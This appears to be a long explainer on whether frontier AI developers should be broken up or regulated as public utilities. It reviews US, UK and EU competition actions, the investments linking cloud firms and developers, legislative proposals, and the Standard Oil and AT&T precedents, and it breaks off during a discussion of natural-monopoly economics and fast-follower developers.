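# Should Frontier AI Companies Be Broken Up or Regulated as Public Utilities?

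## The companies, the legal tools and what authorities have done so far

Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Many other businesses build their products on these companies' models. Some lawyers, economists and politicians therefore want governments to treat frontier developers as earlier governments treated oil trusts, railways and telephone networks.

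Advocates of intervention propose two kinds of remedy. A break-up would split a company or force it to sell some of its businesses or shareholdings. Public-utility regulation would keep the company whole but impose standing rules, such as a duty to serve all customers on similar terms, price controls and limits on what else it may own. Opponents reply that the developers already compete hard and that either remedy would slow them down for little gain. American agencies and courts matter most because most of the companies are American, but British and European authorities have examined many of the same deals.

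### Who holds which layer

AI depends on a chain of industries called the AI stack. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, described it in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Specialised chips are at the bottom. The next layer is cloud computing, the business of renting out data centres full of those chips. The models are above that, and the applications people use, such as ChatGPT or the AI features in Microsoft Office, are at the top.

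Nvidia leads in chips. It designs them and pays manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them. Its software platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a customer who changes chips may have to rewrite software too. By Nvidia's estimate, four million developers were using CUDA in May 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud companies. All three design their own AI chips and develop models that compete with those of the companies they fund. Only Google has a leading position at every layer, with its own chips, cloud and Gemini models, and a search engine through which to distribute the models. OpenAI and Anthropic started at the model layer and rent most of their computing power from others.

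Nvidia is also expanding beyond chips. In 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download open models, for $12.9 billion.

### How the money circulates

Cloud companies own large parts of the independent developers. FTC staff collected the publicly reported figures for three partnerships as they stood in January 2025:

| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending promised by the developer |
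|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact public figure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The sums have since grown. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings. The press has reported that both Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic are non-voting.

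In September 2025, Nvidia also announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. In early 2026, it agreed to buy $30 billion of shares instead. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia hardware.

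FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer that has promised to spend a large part of the money on that company's cloud. The cash comes back as revenue, and the investor keeps its shares. The investor also risks less than the headline figure suggests. One cloud company noted in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could use the data centres itself or rent them to someone else. At least one of the companies has said publicly that separate teams negotiate its investments and its cloud contracts. But in internal documents, several companies appear to have treated the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal.

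Cloud companies and AI developers are connected by more than shares. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company received weekly data on its partner's revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

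### What the law allows

American antitrust law rests on a few short provisions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a pact between two developers to fix prices. Section 2 bans monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power through improper conduct. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers and share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. This can include buying a minority stake as well as a full takeover. Companies must also notify the government of many large deals before they close, so that officials have time to sue to block them.

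The Department of Justice and the FTC enforce these laws, and injured parties can also sue. Whoever sues must prove that a particular company violated them.

Being large is not illegal, and neither is gaining a monopoly by making a better product. The present enforcers accept that principle. President Trump put Andrew Ferguson in charge of the FTC in January 2025. In *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, a speech to a conservative audience, Ferguson (2026) said that sound antitrust policy "does not take issue with 'bigness' as such". He objects to concentrated market power that does damage.

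A break-up comes at the end of this process, as a remedy after the government proves a violation or the company agrees to settle. The famous examples are Standard Oil, dissolved in 1911, and AT&T, divided in the 1980s. Judges have since become wary of break-ups. Ferguson cited a 2001 appeals court decision that declined to endorse the break-up of Microsoft and warned against "radical structural relief", and a 2025 ruling against Google that repeated the warning. Such cases also take years. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 and lost in 2025. It sued Amazon in 2023 and expected a trial in 2027. According to Ferguson, expert witnesses alone can cost the government tens of millions of dollars in such a case.

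Utility regulation, by contrast, needs a statute, because no court can invent a duty to serve or a price cap for an entire industry. Such a statute binds every company that fits its definition from the first day, whether or not the company has done wrong. Congress has not passed one for AI models, so an agency would have no legal basis today for regulating OpenAI as a utility. An agency could seek to break up the company under existing law, but it would have to show a violation.

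### The record under Lina Khan

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, is the best-known member of the neo-Brandeisian school, named after Justice Louis Brandeis, whose members want antitrust law to limit private power as well as high prices. In January 2024 her commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over information about the three partnerships in the table. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study a market without accusing anyone.

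The staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president. They described the contracts and named three things to watch. A cloud company might hold back computing power from developers other than its partner. Contracts and technical differences might make it hard for a developer to switch cloud providers. And the cloud company sees confidential information that could help it build competing products. The staff did not say whether anyone had broken the law, and wrote that they had not done a formal economic analysis. Khan went further in the FTC's announcement, saying the report showed how such partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

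Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to its chapter on future risks. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he advised readers to skip that chapter or to read it "with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three deals could not support conclusions about an industry. He was right on that point, because the study contains no evidence that any rival was refused computing power or paid more for it. The account of the contract terms is more reliable, since it comes largely from the companies' own documents, and Ferguson called those insights valuable.

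Khan's FTC also opened a more forceful investigation, into Microsoft. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported in November that the agency had sent Microsoft a detailed demand for information after more than a year of informal interviews with the company's competitors and business partners. About a third of the questions concerned AI and reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, removing a possible competitor.

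### Britain, the European Union and France

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a report in September 2023 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models at issue here. In an April 2024 update, it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA warned that these companies could restrict access to chips and data, steer customers towards their own AI services, and use partnerships to strengthen their existing positions.

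The CMA then looked at five deals and blocked none. Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral fell outside the CMA's merger powers, as did Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection did count as a merger, but the CMA saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. The OpenAI case took the longest, at 15 months. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. In four of the five cases, the CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction and did not rule on whether the deal harmed competition.

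Since 2025 the CMA has had a second power, which resembles utility regulation more than antitrust. It can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a given activity and then impose rules of conduct without proving an offence. In October 2025 it designated Google's search business, including the AI summaries that appear among the results but not the Gemini assistant. Microsoft's business software could receive the same status, according to *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance* (Hale, 2026). *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the CMA's concern that customers find it too difficult to switch.

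In January 2024, the European Commission asked for evidence on competition in generative AI and checked whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. It decided it could not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. In November 2025, it began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest digital companies. The next month, it opened antitrust investigations into Meta, over WhatsApp terms that shut out other companies' AI assistants, and into Google, over its use of publishers' material for AI.

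France's Autorité de la concurrence published a non-binding opinion on the sector in June 2024. It found that the need for chips, cloud capacity, data and skilled staff favoured the large digital companies. It singled out the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and Nvidia's investments in specialist cloud providers such as CoreWeave. It recommended closer scrutiny of minority stakes and asked the Commission to consider applying the Digital Markets Act to cloud services that offer access to AI models.

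### The second Trump administration

The new administration rejected parts of Khan's approach but kept her main investigations open. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review inherited investigations and orders, and to drop or change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The clearest result so far came in December 2025, when the agency cancelled a consumer protection order against Rytr, which Khan's FTC had pursued because customers could use its writing tool to produce fake reviews. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the significance of the partnership study uncertain.

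In August 2026, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new releases almost every week, as Casper (2026) reported in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. He would not say whether four or five developers were enough, though he thought it a good sign that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. He saw the danger in chips, energy and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze the developers that depend on it or a company could buy control of a chokepoint. On inputs he is closer to Khan's staff than the tone of his dissent suggests, but unlike them he treats the model layer as healthy. Frequent releases are fair evidence of rivalry today, but weak evidence about who will still be able to pay for the next generation of models.

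The Microsoft investigation has continued under him. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the FTC sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. The agency wanted to know whether Microsoft makes its software harder or more expensive to use on other clouds, and whether it bundles AI into Windows and Office. The FTC had made no final decision by February, and later in the year Feiner's *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* still described a case as a possibility.

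In the autumn of 2026 the FTC turned to OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, this time under consumer-protection law. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the agency would examine whether the companies had used unfair or deceptive practices and whether rogue AI agents had harmed consumers. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported, citing a spokesperson, that by late October the agency had demanded documents from both companies and testimony from Anthropic's executives. Ferguson had argued in his March speech that consumer-protection cases are quicker and cheaper than antitrust cases and restrain powerful companies just as much. Such a case can lead to fines, refunds and changes of practice, but it offers no obvious route to a break-up.

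The White House also has more say over antitrust enforcement than it had when Lina Khan chaired the FTC. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC "as beholden to the White House" as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

### Nvidia

The Justice Department, which handles Nvidia, has been conducting a broad antitrust investigation of the company's practices for years, and it was still open in late October 2026, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) explains that officials are also reviewing whether the Hugging Face purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. A chipmaker that owned the main library of open models could, in theory, make those models run best on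 its own chips.

Another inquiry concerns Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of its employees instead of buying the company. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* describes an investigation into whether the companies structured the deal this way to avoid merger review. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all made similar deals with AI start-ups in 2024. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC would look into the practice, and Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that the agencies can still challenge such a deal after it closes. If the department decides that licensing a company's technology and hiring many of its employees amounts to an acquisition, the 2024 deals would be open to question too.

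Seyfferth (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported in November that three Justice Department matters could affect Nvidia, one of them an antitrust investigation. None has led to a published complaint against the company.

### Musk's lawsuits and other private cases

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, has challenged it in two lawsuits. His main suit accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. It ended in May 2026 with a verdict for OpenAI because the statute of limitations had run out before Musk sued. That suit had once included antitrust claims, among them that OpenAI had pressed investors not to fund its rivals. A judge refused in March 2025 to grant an injunction based on those claims, and they did not go to the jury. Musk's company xAI filed the second suit in Texas in August 2025, against Apple and OpenAI. xAI argues that Apple's decision to build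 ChatGPT into the iPhone shuts other chatbots out of the market. The judge in that case rejected the first attempt to dismiss it, which means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

A group of ChatGPT users also sued Microsoft for requiring OpenAI to use only its cloud, a requirement that bears directly on the exclusive terms in the FTC study. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but left other parts of the suit in place, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

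### Has anyone sought a break-up?

No American, British or EU authority has ordered the breakup of a frontier developer's AI business or asked a court to order one. The closest attempt came in November 2024, when the Justice Department proposed, in its case over Google's search monopoly, that Google sell its holdings in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. The department withdrew that proposal in March 2025, under the new administration.

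## The case for breaking up AI companies or regulating them as utilities

Advocates of break-ups and advocates of utility rules both argue that when many businesses depend on a service that only a few companies supply, the suppliers gain power over those businesses. The suppliers can raise prices, favour their own products over those of customers who compete with them, and spend the profits on political influence. AI models are becoming such a service. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that about half of the start-ups in two recent intakes at Y Combinator, a leading start-up investor, were building AI applications, most of them on top of large general-purpose models.

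The harm could go well beyond prices. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that a few executives and shareholders would collect much of the wealth from a concentrated AI industry and gain influence over politics and public information. A failure at one supplier could also disrupt everything built on it. They suspect that bias and poor privacy also result partly from weak competition. In their hypothetical example, the owner of a cancer-diagnosis program with exclusive data could charge more and spend less on accuracy because hospitals would have no alternative. They do not guarantee that competition would cure such faults.

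Tim Wu, the Columbia law professor who proposed net neutrality in 2003, draws on history to make the argument. In *The Age of Extraction* (2025), he describes platforms that attract other businesses by being useful and then, once those businesses cannot easily leave, take a growing share of what they earn. His preferred models are the requirement, enforced by English courts by the fourteenth century, that innkeepers serve travellers without discrimination, and the rules American regulators wrote in 1971 to protect computer services that depended on the telephone network.

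The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, is more hostile to the companies themselves. In its submission on the federal AI Action Plan, it argued that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple innovate less than smaller firms do and hold others back. It called their partnerships with AI developers "de facto mergers", a stronger claim than the FTC's staff made about similar deals.

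The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also complains in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that most work done in the name of AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry. Wu's neutrality rules would not address that complaint, because ten competing developers could write their own safety standards as easily as three.

### What a break-up would split

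When Axios asked Senator Bernie Sanders in October 2025 whether the government should break up OpenAI, he said it should, but he did not say how the company should be divided. He mostly cited worries about lost jobs, AI companions and superintelligence, which a break-up would not obviously fix. OpenAI replied that it was competing with much larger technology companies.

OpenAI is awkward to split by layer because it rents most of its computing power. The obvious split would separate its models from ChatGPT, which would then buy access to the models as other applications do. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own far more that a government could separate.

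Sanders's more specific 2026 proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Office of Senator Sanders), would make large AI companies give up all other business. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, published a different plan, the National AI Charter Act, a framework that has not been introduced as a bill. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) compares the plan to the charters that national banks must hold. The details below come from the text of Sanders's bill and from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

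| | Sanders's bill | Jayapal's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI | All AI companies; those worth $1 billion or more need a charter from Congress, the rest from a new agency |
| Chips, data centres and models under one owner | Allowed | Infrastructure or AI systems, but not both |
| AI and search under one owner | Banned | Banned |
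| Timing | Separation within 90 days | Charter renewed every ten years |
| Public shareholding | 50 percent | None described |

The two plans would affect Google very differently. Sanders's bill would make it give up its AI business, but the new company could keep the chips, the AI data centres and the Gemini models together. Jayapal's plan would also separate the models from the infrastructure. It would ban shared board members, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundles, which would cover many of the links between cloud companies and developers. Jayapal confirmed that Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

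Both plans have gaps. Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", although the definition would determine which businesses need a charter and what they must sell. Sanders's bill would bar any entity with another business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this ban could exclude pension funds and ordinary investment funds as well as Microsoft.

In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that AI's dangers have a common source in market structure and the pursuit of profit, so Congress should address them together. Besides promoting competition, her proposed charter would put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each company's board, require federal approval for high-risk systems, and let federal inspectors trigger an emergency shutdown. Her plan is therefore a licensing system that includes structural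 separation, though Congress could adopt either part without the other.

The economic argument for separation is easier to find in Narechania and Sitaraman. They cite as precedent the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in. A railway that also owned a coal mine had a reason to give rival mines worse service. A cloud company that owns a model has a similar reason to favour it when chips are scarce. Separation removes that motive, and it is easy to enforce because an inspector only needs to know what a company owns, not how it treated each customer.

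### The utility toolkit

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he expects intelligence to become a utility like electricity or water. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, explains what that would mean in law. Governments have applied utility rules to railways, banks and telephone companies, and also to grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. No checklist decided which businesses qualified, but they tended to have three features in common:

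- Other people used them as a means to something else, as a farmer uses a railway to reach a market.
- They sold a service, which a customer could not buy from one person and resell to another like a sack of grain.
- Something limited competition. One or a few firms could serve the whole market efficiently, the service became more valuable as more people joined, customers found it hard to switch, or the firms had to connect with one another.

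Cloud computing and paid access to models clearly have the first two features. The third is harder to establish. Switching providers is costly for a business that has built its software around one cloud, but many applications already let users choose between models from several developers. Whether AI has the economics of a natural monopoly is still in dispute.

Utility law offers several tools, and the advocates do not want all of them at every layer.

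| Tool | What it does | Where advocates would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Bars a company at one layer from owning businesses at another | Between cloud computing and the layers above it |
| Nondiscrimination rule | Requires similar terms for similar customers, including rivals | Cloud services and closed models |
| Price regulation | Lets a regulator set or limit charges | Sometimes added to a nondiscrimination rule |
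| Interoperability rule | Makes services work together, so that customers can switch or combine them | Mainly cloud services |
| Industrial policy | Directs public money towards new suppliers | Mainly chips |
| Public option | Provides a government-backed alternative | Cloud services, data and models |

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer such rules to antitrust cases because the rules apply before the harm occurs. They think the industry is stable enough to regulate because its layers and main suppliers stay the same even as the products change every few months. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to the American semiconductor industry, and Narechania and Sitaraman point out that such subsidies can strengthen the existing leaders unless officials deliberately spend some of the money on challengers.

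Cloud computing is the strongest candidate for regulation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the market, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025). They also compete with some of their own customers. Ramzanali would start with interoperability and nondiscrimination rules and turn to separation only if necessary. A nondiscrimination rule lets a company keep any real savings from owning several layers of the AI supply chain, but someone has to monitor its behavior.

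Narechania and Sitaraman argue that open models, which anyone can download, don't remove the need for these measures, because such models still need chips and cloud services, leaving their users dependent on the same few suppliers. They also note that some licences forbid uses that would challenge the model's owner. They predicted that open models might quickly fall behind closed ones, but this now looks doubtful, since Ramzanali and Rajan cite evidence that the gap has narrowed. The argument about chips and cloud services does not depend on that prediction.

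### A neutrality rule, tested on Windsurf

Writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre that Sitaraman directs, Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted the most detailed utility rule for the model layer. They build their case around Windsurf, a start-up that makes software to help programmers write code and that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic also sold its own coding product, Claude Code.

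In early May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was reserving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors.

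OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders and to license its technology, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. By November 2025, Windsurf was again offering Claude among more than 20 models. But in January 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had blocked a customer of one of its customers, stopping xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool.

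The proposed rule would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, reliability or model version. The wording comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed the telephone monopoly. A developer could not give scarce computing capacity to its own affiliates first, charge customers for switching to another model, or use a customer's confidential information to compete with that customer. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. It could still charge more for faster service and refuse service to prevent fraud, stop security threats or comply with sanctions.

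Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that the rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Under their draft that is likely but not certain, because Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its chief competitor is not "similarly situated" to an independent one. The draft expressly bars a model provider from favoring customers in which it has a stake over those in which it has none, but it does not mention customers that belong to a rival provider. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence, though it would then have to decide whether Anthropic must sell its best model to OpenAI. The draft also has no size threshold, so it would bind a small developer with a few customers as well as Google.

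Windsurf knew it had been cut off, but *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points to subtler ways to disadvantage a customer, such as slower responses or a lower place in the queue. These can ruin a product that has to answer instantly. Outsiders can hardly detect them, and the provider can always blame a shortage of capacity. A regulator would need access to the company's records to check that it follows any policy on priority it publishes. Ramzanali and Rajan interpret the FTC's partnership study as describing one such case, in which a cloud company put a start-up behind its partner in the queue for leading chips. The FTC's staff treated such favouritism as a risk to watch.

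Ramzanali and Rajan think the rule is worth having even if the leading developer changes every few months. They call this pattern "serial monopoly," in which each leader holds power briefly, but even a brief loss of access can kill a start-up. OpenAI's share of spending on access to models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, when Anthropic had 40 percent. Those figures suggest that customers can switch, but not that a start-up could do it in five days.

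Congress could pass such a rule directly, which is the route the paper recommends. The FTC could also try to write one under its power over unfair methods of competition, but the paper predicts that companies would sue. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) makes a similar proposal. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) instead includes a bill that would make large online platforms open their services to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The bill would help a start-up's shopping agent get into a large online store, but it would not guarantee the start-up access to a model to run the agent on.

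### Public ownership

A public option would give AI companies' customers an alternative without breaking up or regulating the companies. The government might run data centres for researchers and small businesses, or train a model that anyone could use. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, says that such services should be open to everyone, controlled by the public and permanently maintained as public goods. The commitment to permanence is meant to reassure businesses that build on them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposes combining publicly owned cloud services, data and models with utility rules for private companies, and argues that this would strengthen national security by preserving competition.

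The cost of a public cloud depends partly on when the government creates it. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 paper on what Congress should do if the AI investment boom ends in a crash. One proposal is to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. The government would presumably pay far less for them than for new ones, although it would still have to keep replacing the chips.

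Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, went further in August 2026. They argued that the government should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. The plan would apply only if the companies failed. Unlike a public option, which would compete with private owners, nationalisation would replace them. Their later essay, *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), begins with curbing the power of big technology companies, starting with data centres. Developers would have to match the centres' power consumption with new clean energy and make annual payments, under binding agreements, to the places that host them.

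Senator Sanders's bill would make the public half-owner of AI companies while they are still thriving. Each covered company would issue enough new shares to give a public fund 50 percent. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value, minus its running costs, on payments and services for the public. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies. That ban would be hard to apply because one owner would hold half of every major developer and be instructed to promote the same goals at all of them.

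### Standard Oil, AT&T and Bell Labs

The 1911 break-up of Standard Oil is the most famous, but it did little at first to increase competition. The Supreme Court upheld an order that made the parent company hand its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, so the same people owned all the separated companies. Many of those companies kept to their old regions for years. Standard's share of American refining had fallen from about 90 percent to about two-thirds before the break-up, as rivals opened new oilfields.

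The lesson about ownership applies directly to AI, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia hold stakes in developers that are supposed to compete with one another or with them. The method of division applies less well, because Standard Oil's subsidiaries had their own refineries and customers. A court could give two successors to OpenAI a copy of the same model, but it would have to divide the researchers and chips between them.

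AT&T was regulated as a utility for most of the twentieth century. It ran the bulk of the American telephone network as a monopoly, while federal and state regulators supervised its rates. Under this arrangement, it brought telephones to almost every household, but it also forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines until federal regulators ended that ban in 1968. Price regulation did not stop AT&T from favouring its own manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule is meant to prevent this kind of favouritism.

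The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the telephone business. In the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of most other industries and to license all its existing patents without charge. These included patents on the transistor, which AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented in 1947.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, used the 7,820 patents that AT&T had to open under the settlement to test whether a dominant company's patents hold back other inventors. It compared how often later patents from other companies cited AT&T's patents and similar inventions from the same years and technical fields. After the settlement, citations to AT&T's patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for most of the rise.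 But the study found no increase in telephone equipment, where newcomers had free access to the technology but could not reach customers because AT&T still controlled the market through Western Electric.

Defenders of large companies, however, argue that Bell Labs produced the transistor and information theory because telephone customers paid for its research through their bills and AT&T did not have to worry about a competitor with lower costs. The 2020 study cannot settle that argument because it measures what other companies did with existing inventions, not whether a competitive telephone industry would have paid to develop them.

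The 1984 break-up of AT&T came closer to testing this. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms, and kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. Long-distance prices fell as competitors such as MCI expanded, but the regional companies remained local monopolies and later merged with one another. One of them bought AT&T itself in 2005. Bell Labs gradually moved towards shorter-term work, but Watzinger and Schnitzer found that total American telecommunications patenting increased after the break-up and that companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the growth.

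Like AT&T, some AI companies supply businesses they also compete with, but the differences matter more when choosing a remedy. AT&T had no serious rival for most of its customers, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same ones. A telephone call in 1970 was much like one in 1960, so regulators had time to work out a fair price for it. The 1956 remedy would also be harder to apply to AI, because patents are already public, whereas developers keep their best models secret. An order to share those models would give rivals, and possibly criminals, a working system.

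The closest parallel to Bell Labs is the way AI developers raise money. Companies have invested profits from cloud computing, search and chips to fund much of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, as telephone bills paid for the transistor. Banning these investments would remove the conflict of interest that worries Narechania and Sitaraman, but the developers would have to find the money elsewhere.

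## The case against, and whether the market tends to monopoly

Utility regulation is easiest to justify in a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two. Competition in such a market duplicates expensive equipment and tends not to last. A break-up would achieve little, because one of the successors would probably outgrow the others. If the market for AI models is not a natural monopoly, competition may restrain the developers without a regulator.

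### Why one firm might win

*Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) makes the economic argument that the market tends to monopoly. A developer pays for training once, and each answer from the trained model costs little. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the number of customers grows, so the largest developer can charge the least. User data could add to its advantage, because a developer with more users collects more conversations that it can use to improve its model, and a better model attracts more users.

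Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the most capable models. They added that one company can make several models more cheaply than several companies can, and that chips, data and skilled staff are scarce. Earlier that year, a leaked memo by a senior Google engineer had claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real protection against newcomers. Vipra and Korinek disagreed with this claim for the most capable models, but expected intense competition just behind them. They thought the most advanced developers might need utility-style rules on price, quality and access.

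Economists test for a natural monopoly by asking whether costs are subadditive, meaning that one firm can produce the total quantity demanded for less than two firms would spend if they split it. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of production and Q1 and Q2 are the two firms' shares of the total quantity Q.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses rough figures of $1 billion to train a leading model and $5 billion to answer its users' questions. The first row below uses those figures, and the other rows vary them.

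| Training cost per firm | Cost of serving all users | One firm spends | Two firms spend | Extra cost of a second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $55 billion | $105 billion | 91% |
| $50 billion | $250 billion | $300 billion | $350 billion | 17% |

By the textbook definition, all three rows describe a natural monopoly, including the one built on Goldstein and Salib's own figures. Their title overstates their finding, which is that a market can support a second firm. OpenAI alone expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, enough to cover both firms' costs in the first row. In the second row, a market worth $80 billion would support one firm but bankrupt two. Whether a market can support two firms depends on the ratio of fixed cost to demand, which is why the third row looks like the first.

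Costs may also stop being subadditive if a growing firm has to pay more for each extra unit, for instance because it has used up the cheap electricity. Adding a second firm might then cost less than expanding the first.

The ratio could move either way. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. At that pace a $1 billion run becomes a $50 billion run in just under four years, and demand would have to grow fiftyfold to keep up.

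### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib's main answer is that a competitor does not have to match the leader's spending. Fast followers, which match the leading models some months later at much lower cost, can take the leader's customers. They cite an Epoch estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million to match two years later. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader can still come fairly close.

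Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in late 2024 reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. The model was well ahead of GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million, and slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. They compare this to a world in which the cost of laying railway track halved every eight months, so that the first railway would not have stayed a monopoly for long.

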